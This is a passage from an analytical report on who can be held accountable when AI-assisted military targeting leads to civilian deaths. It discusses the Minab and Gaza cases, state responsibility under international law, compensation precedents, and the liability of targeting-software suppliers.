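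Officers who described Lavender to +972 said that in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. They said the army dropped this check for low-ranking men marked with the help of AI, to save time. If that is true, most mistakes in those strikes would never have become cases. This is the best evidence from Gaza that machine recommendations reduced accountability, because the change reportedly applied to the targets that software had marked. But the officers were anonymous, and the army disputes much of what they said about Lavender.

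### What the comparison can bear

Minab looks worse than the earlier American cases mainly because the government has not admitted what it did.

| Mistake | Time until the responsible government admitted it | Time until it or an ally published findings |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Same day | 7 weeks |
| British Tornado, 2003 | Same day | About 14 months |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 3 days | 7 months |
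| Kabul car, 2021 | 19 days | 9 weeks |
| Minab school, 2026 | Still not admitted after 271 days | Still unpublished after 271 days |

The wait for findings is long, but the British took over a year to publish theirs on the Tornado. The lack of an admission is more unusual, and software does not explain it. The military had strong evidence early on, and it could not easily deny firing a Tomahawk missile when Iran has none. The delay fits an administration that had already cut civilian protection staff and was protecting its account of the war in an election year. Anyone who blames AI for the silence would have to show that the Pentagon, which admitted the Kabul mistake in less than three weeks, would also have admitted this one if its planners had used only the old database.

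Software could still affect who takes the blame once the report appears. If the Pentagon publishes a summary that lists "overreliance on AI" alongside old imagery and staff cuts, it can promise better software and discipline nobody. That would misplace the blame, because people decided to cut the staff and, if CNN's sources are right, to bypass the alerts. It would also resemble the response to the Kabul strike, when the military blamed a process.

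Better evidence would come from ordinary mistakes. Within one army and campaign, researchers could compare wrongful strikes that began with a machine recommendation and those that began with a human analyst. They would need to know how often the army investigated each kind, how often it found fault, and the rank of anyone it punished. The number of punishments alone could mislead. An army that went from two punishments for 20 wrongful strikes to four for 100 would have punished more people, but the rate would have fallen from 10 punishments per 100 wrongful strikes to 4.

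There are far too few famous cases to show whether machine recommendations weaken responsibility. Suppose that an army punishes someone after 5 per cent of wrongful strikes, and that machine recommendations halve that figure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 900 wrongful strikes with machine recommendations and 900 without. Only armies could have records of that many, and only if they checked who died and recorded where each target came from. The US Congress could demand such records. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask the Pentagon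 about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

An experiment could test part of the claim without secret files. Researchers could give military lawyers and investigating officers the same account of a mistaken strike, telling half of them that software had proposed the target and the other half that an analyst had. If the first group recommended discipline less often, or for lower ranks, that would show that machine advice reduces accountability when all else is equal. The written reasons from real inquiries would also be useful. If investigators repeatedly closed cases because an officer had followed an approved system, but did not accept the same excuse from an officer who had followed an approved informant, the software would be lowering the standard to which officers are held.

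## Whether states and suppliers can be held to account instead

If an army punishes nobody for a mistaken strike, the victims' families can still turn to the state that carried it out or the company that supplied the software. A claim against the state does not require proof that any officer was guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

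The UN's International Law Commission set out the general rules in the articles on state responsibility it adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so what soldiers do in an official capacity counts as the state's own conduct, even if they disobey orders. The state must repair the harm as far as it can, pay for what it cannot repair, or give satisfaction, such as an apology.

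### When software proposes the target

The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that military AI raises no unique problem under these rules. She imagines a base whose defence system flags a group of people approaching at night. Sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders an attack, but the people are villagers carrying machetes to protect themselves from the fighters they are fleeing. The commander's order is an act of the state. The legal outcome depends on whether the commander did what was feasible to verify the target, not on whether the mistake came from the software or the sentries.

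Pacholska is right about attribution, but a state is responsible only if there is also a breach. She thinks that an attack on civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. Other scholars argue that the basic rule should forbid such attacks whatever the attacker believed, because the Protocol mentions wilfulness only when it defines grave breaches. She responds by citing official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, and a 2005 award on shelling by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries set up after their war of 1998 to 2000. She admits that the support is modest, and part of it comes from states that might have to pay under the stricter reading.

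If Pacholska is right, the family of the schoolteacher whom the careful officer killed has no claim. She accepts that this is a responsibility gap but traces it to IHL, not AI.

She leaves open whether wrong intelligence from AI is a mistake of fact or a technical error, which lawyers traditionally do not treat as a breach. "Technical error" hardly fits target recommendations, because software that marks one civilian in a hundred as a target may be working as its designers expected, unlike a missile whose fin breaks. The 2001 articles excuse a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance impossible, but an error is hardly unforeseen if the army has already measured its software's error rate.

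A state's officers together also know more than any one of them. In a case like Minab, the officer who approves the strike may make an honest mistake, but the people who failed to update the planners' database also work for the state, and their failure may breach its duty of constant care. If only the approving officer's knowledge counted, a state could protect itself by keeping its offices ignorant of one another's findings. State responsibility therefore handles the problem of many hands better than criminal law does, because no single person has to have known everything.

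### Wrong target data at Mekele

The Claims Commission's 2004 award on the bombing of Mekele is the closest precedent for an error involving computers. On 5 June 1998 Eritrea sent four sorties against the Ethiopian town, whose airport was a lawful target. The third and fourth dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ayder neighbourhood. Ethiopia said the bombs killed 53 civilians, 12 of them schoolchildren. It also claimed the attack was deliberate, which the commission did not accept.

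The commissioners considered several other explanations. Eritrea had little experience with these weapons, and the people who programmed and flew the aircraft were "utterly inexperienced". In the confusion of the day, both sorties could have received inaccurate target data. The third pilot might have released his bombs too early because of computer or human error, or to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and the fourth might then have aimed at the smoke.

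The commissioners did not have to decide which explanation was true. They held Eritrea liable because it had not taken all feasible precautions, and criticised it for not acting afterwards to prevent a repeat. By the same reasoning, a family bombed because of a machine recommendation would not have to prove whether the error came from the engineer, the threshold or the analyst. The state could not excuse itself by blaming the data, since its own people chose the data and decided who would handle it.

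The comparison is limited because an aiming computer directs bombs at a target people have chosen, whereas a decision support system may propose the target itself. Two bad sorties out of four were also strong evidence of poor preparation. A tribunal would find it harder to infer a breach from one bad recommendation among hundreds, especially if it agreed with the committee on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia that a few failures do not prove precautions inadequate.

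### Paying without fault

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed a way to compensate victims when nobody was at fault. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of IHL that no person intended or recklessly risked. She wanted states to be strictly liable for these "war torts", much as a company that uses explosives must often pay for the damage even if it was careful. In 2022 she proposed a broader system in which states would pay for civilian harm in war, whether or not the attack was lawful.

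The broader version suits machine recommendations better. If states had to pay only for mistakes that began with software, a state could avoid paying by using human analysts, even if they made more mistakes.

Strict liability would also give armies a financial reason to check targets. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes from the imaginary list in which 26 per cent of the names are wrong. About 264 targets would be civilians, compared with about 70 if analysts first made the stronger check that left 7 per cent wrong. At $5,000 a death, which Germany paid after a strike near Kunduz in 2009, the check would save about $970,000 in compensation. At $250,000, roughly the average that the United States paid for Iranians killed on the airliner in 1988, it would save $48.5 million. Analysts would have to check about 1,330 names to find 1,000 targets, which would take 665 hours at half an hour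 each, so the check would cost far less than it saved even at the lower rate.

But the treasury would pay, and the general who sets the pace of attacks might never notice the cost unless it came out of his command's budget. A state that had to pay for every death it acknowledged would also have a new reason to acknowledge fewer, so victims would need someone outside the army to establish who died.

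### Relying on an informant or an ally

The strike near Kunduz shows how hard it is to make a state pay compensation when an officer believed wrong information. On 4 September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen and that were stuck on a sandbank. An informant had repeatedly told the Germans by telephone that only insurgents were there. The pilots suggested flying low to scatter the people around the tankers, but Klein refused. The bombs killed dozens of people, including two young sons of Abdul Hanan.

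German prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had believed that no civilians were present. Germany's highest civil court rejected compensation claims in 2016. The court held that the ordinary law on officials' liability did not cover combat missions abroad, and that Klein had breached no duty in any case. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights considered only whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly, and found that it had. The payments of $5,000 were voluntary and went to the families of 91 dead and to 11 injured people.

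A Dutch court was more demanding about a 2007 bombing in the Afghan district of Chora. The district court in The Hague (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022) held that the state's reports and logbooks did not support its reason for attacking a walled farmhouse. According to *Dutch bombing of quala during battle for Chora deemed unlawful* (2022), by the claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the state had failed to show that a "reasonable commander" had enough information to treat the farmhouse as a military target. The court therefore ruled the bombing unlawful.

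Missing evidence usually helps the accused officer in a criminal trial, but in Chora it counted against the state. That gives armies a reason to keep good records. A state that could show such a court only a score of 83, without the test results needed to interpret it, would probably lose.

The Dutch case over Hawija, in Iraq, tests whether a state can be held to account when an ally holds the evidence. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory, and the explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding area. The Dutch government says at least 70 civilians died, while the Dutch peace organisation PAX puts the figure at 85 or more.

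The state argued in its defence that the collateral damage estimate had predicted only a very small risk, to a building next to the factory. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state said it could not produce the target file because most of it was classified information held by the United States. The victims' lawyers replied that the Dutch military could have known about the danger of a large secondary explosion, an effect that Dorsey says many models omit.

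The court ordered the state to supply more information in an interim judgment, which the Nuhanovic Foundation dates to 17 January 2024. Other judges were to decide whether the state could withhold the classified material, so the final judgment may rest on incomplete information. The interim judgment is the latest known ruling. An internal note from the Ministerie van Defensie (2026), the Dutch defence ministry, described the case as pending on 13 July 2026. *News 2026* (2026), from the claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, runs to 27 November and lists no judgment.

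A commission of inquiry concluded that the Netherlands' own intelligence was structurally inadequate for the mission, according to a February letter to parliament from the Ministerie van Defensie (2026). An army that uses an ally's targeting software could be in the same position, able to act on a recommendation without seeing the evidence behind it. The bombing is still the army's own act, so if it could not find out how reliable the recommendation was, it should have to explain why relying on it was reasonable.

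The Dutch government has apologised for Hawija but maintains that the strike was lawful. In May 2026 the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, wrote that the Netherlands is "responsible" for the consequences of a lawful attack but not liable for them (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, 2026). The ministry has spent nearly €4.5 million on projects in the town and promised about €10 million more, but refuses to pay individuals. It fears setting a precedent and says that it would be almost impossible after ten years to establish who suffered what damage. Parliament voted to request a study of payments in well-documented cases. The minister refused to act on that vote, and seven parties challenged her refusal in a set of questions, *Geen uitvoering geven aan de motie Piri* (Piri, Belhirch and colleagues, 2026).

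The Netherlands treated another strike differently. In March 2016 its pilots bombed homes at a university complex in Mosul and killed seven civilians, because American intelligence had wrongly identified the site as an Islamic State complex. The ministry apologised and offered compensation in March 2026, according to Prakken d'Oliveira's *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*. The Dutch state offered to pay for an error in another country's intelligence, and it could do the same for a software error, though these families waited ten years.

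### What suppliers can be guilty of

The International Criminal Court can try a company's employees and directors but not the company. The states that negotiated the Rome Statute rejected a proposal to include companies, as *Of Code and Consequence* recounts. There are older precedents for convicting businessmen. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch, the head of a firm that sold Zyklon B, to death for supplying the gas when he knew the SS would use it to kill people.

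The Rome Statute has two main provisions under which a supplier could be held liable. Under the first, Article 25(3)(c), a person is liable for aiding and abetting a crime if he assists it, including by providing the means, "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that the helper knew his acts assisted the crime, but the word "purpose" seems to require more. In a 2016 case about bribing witnesses, ICC trial judges held that the helper must aim to facilitate the offence and that knowledge is not enough. An executive who sells targeting software for the money can argue that he had no such aim.

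Article 25(3)(d) covers other contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. The contribution must be intentional, but the contributor need only know of "the intention of the group to commit the crime", in the text reproduced by the University of Nottingham, so a profit motive is no defence. The prosecutor must still show that the group intended a crime, and a targeting staff that trusted a bad list did not intend one.

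| What a supplier's engineer knew and did | Aiding and abetting | Common purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that 26 per cent of names were wrong, while the officers honestly trusted the list | Not guilty, because there was no crime to assist | Not guilty, for the same reason |
| Knew that the officers were deliberately attacking civilians, and kept the software running for the fee | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty, if the help was significant |
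| Adjusted the software to help the officers find civilians to attack | Guilty | Guilty |

The case in the first row is the most likely, and under these rules no supplier is guilty in it, because there is no underlying crime. Treating developers as commanders, as Scharf and Bazzy propose, would face the same problem.

Suppliers may find it harder to claim ignorance in future. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, explains that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates while armies use them, and that some armies will rely on suppliers' advice because they do not fully understand the systems. A company that sold bombs might never learn where they fell, but one that maintains targeting software during a war may see its errors every day. That knowledge could satisfy the common-purpose rule if the apparent errors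 turned out to be deliberate attacks. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), a post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, considers whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute.

Closer involvement also exposes suppliers to attack. Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, although the centres provided many civilian services.

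Companies' own rules offer little protection to victims. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) traces how OpenAI revised its limits on military use and argues that such limits are corporate policy, not stable law. Governments have not made up for this. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) finds that the British defence ministry has issued detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI but remarkably little on the law governing it.

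National criminal law can be stricter than the Rome Statute. In 2007, a Dutch appeal court sentenced the trader Frans van Anraat to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes. He had sold Iraq a chemical used to make mustard gas, and the judges found he was aware of how Iraq would use it. Civil claims against suppliers are less promising. In September 2026, the appeal court in The Hague held that another Dutch company, Otjiaha, was not liable for mustard gas allegedly made from its materials, according to Drimble's *Hof* (2026).

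An American case involved a system closer to decision support. Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and the companies that built the Vincennes's Aegis system, alleging that the system's design was defective. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992. It held that the law protects the government from claims arising from combat, and that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people against whom the military directs force. On that reasoning, an American supplier would not have to pay those people even if its software was badly designed.

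A state that supplies targeting software can also be responsible under the 2001 articles if it knowingly helps another state commit a breach. Courts hesitate to enforce such duties. When campaigners tried to stop Dutch arms exports to Israel, the appeal court in The Hague accepted that there was a plausible risk of genocide but said that judges should not, in principle, decide how the state responds (Dutch News, *Court throws out lawsuit aiming to stop arms exports to Israel*, 2025).

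### Blame, immunity and the lack of a court

Compensation does not assign blame to any individual. Germany paid the families near Kunduz and later promoted Klein to general. After Hawija, the commission of inquiry concluded that the Dutch detachment commander should have reported his suspicion of civilian casualties. The ministry had three outsiders examine his conduct, but it does not normally disclose the results of such inquiries, so the families may never learn whether he was found at fault. The 2001 articles do not affect individuals' responsibility, so a state cannot argue that its payment has cleared its officers.

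A ruling against a state, unlike a conviction, can condemn the way several offices worked together even if nobody in them did anything bad enough to punish. That may be the most accurate verdict available for a mistake like the one in the Minab database.

Most victims have no court that could give them a judgment against the attacking state. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany was immune from suit in Italian courts, even for war crimes by German forces in the Second World War. An Iranian court's judgment against the United States would face the same objection. The attacking state's own courts are often closed to victims too. American law bars claims arising from combat in wartime, and Israeli law bars compensation claims by residents of territory that the government has declared hostile, which includes Gaza.

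Claims between states need both sides' consent. Iran sued the United States over the airliner at the International Court of Justice, relying partly on a 1955 treaty between them. The United States settled in 1996 for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the families of 248 Iranian victims, without admitting liability. It has since left that treaty, so Iran could not use it for the Minab strike. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission existed only because both governments agreed to it. In 2009 it awarded Ethiopia about $174 million and Eritrea about $164 million for all their claims, and neither country is known to have paid.

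Suppliers are also becoming harder to hold to account through the International Criminal Court. *Under pressure from Washington, states are withdrawing from the ICC* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) reports that the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced in July that Washington intended to "dismantle" the court, and that Venezuela and Chad said within about two weeks that they would leave.

Large-scale compensation has worked when others could force the state to pay. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council set up a commission that paid claimants about $52 billion, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue. Claimants had to show that the invasion had caused their loss, but not that a particular attack broke IHL. Crootof proposes something similar. But Iraq had lost the war and the Council controlled its oil money, whereas nobody has comparable power over the United States or Israel.
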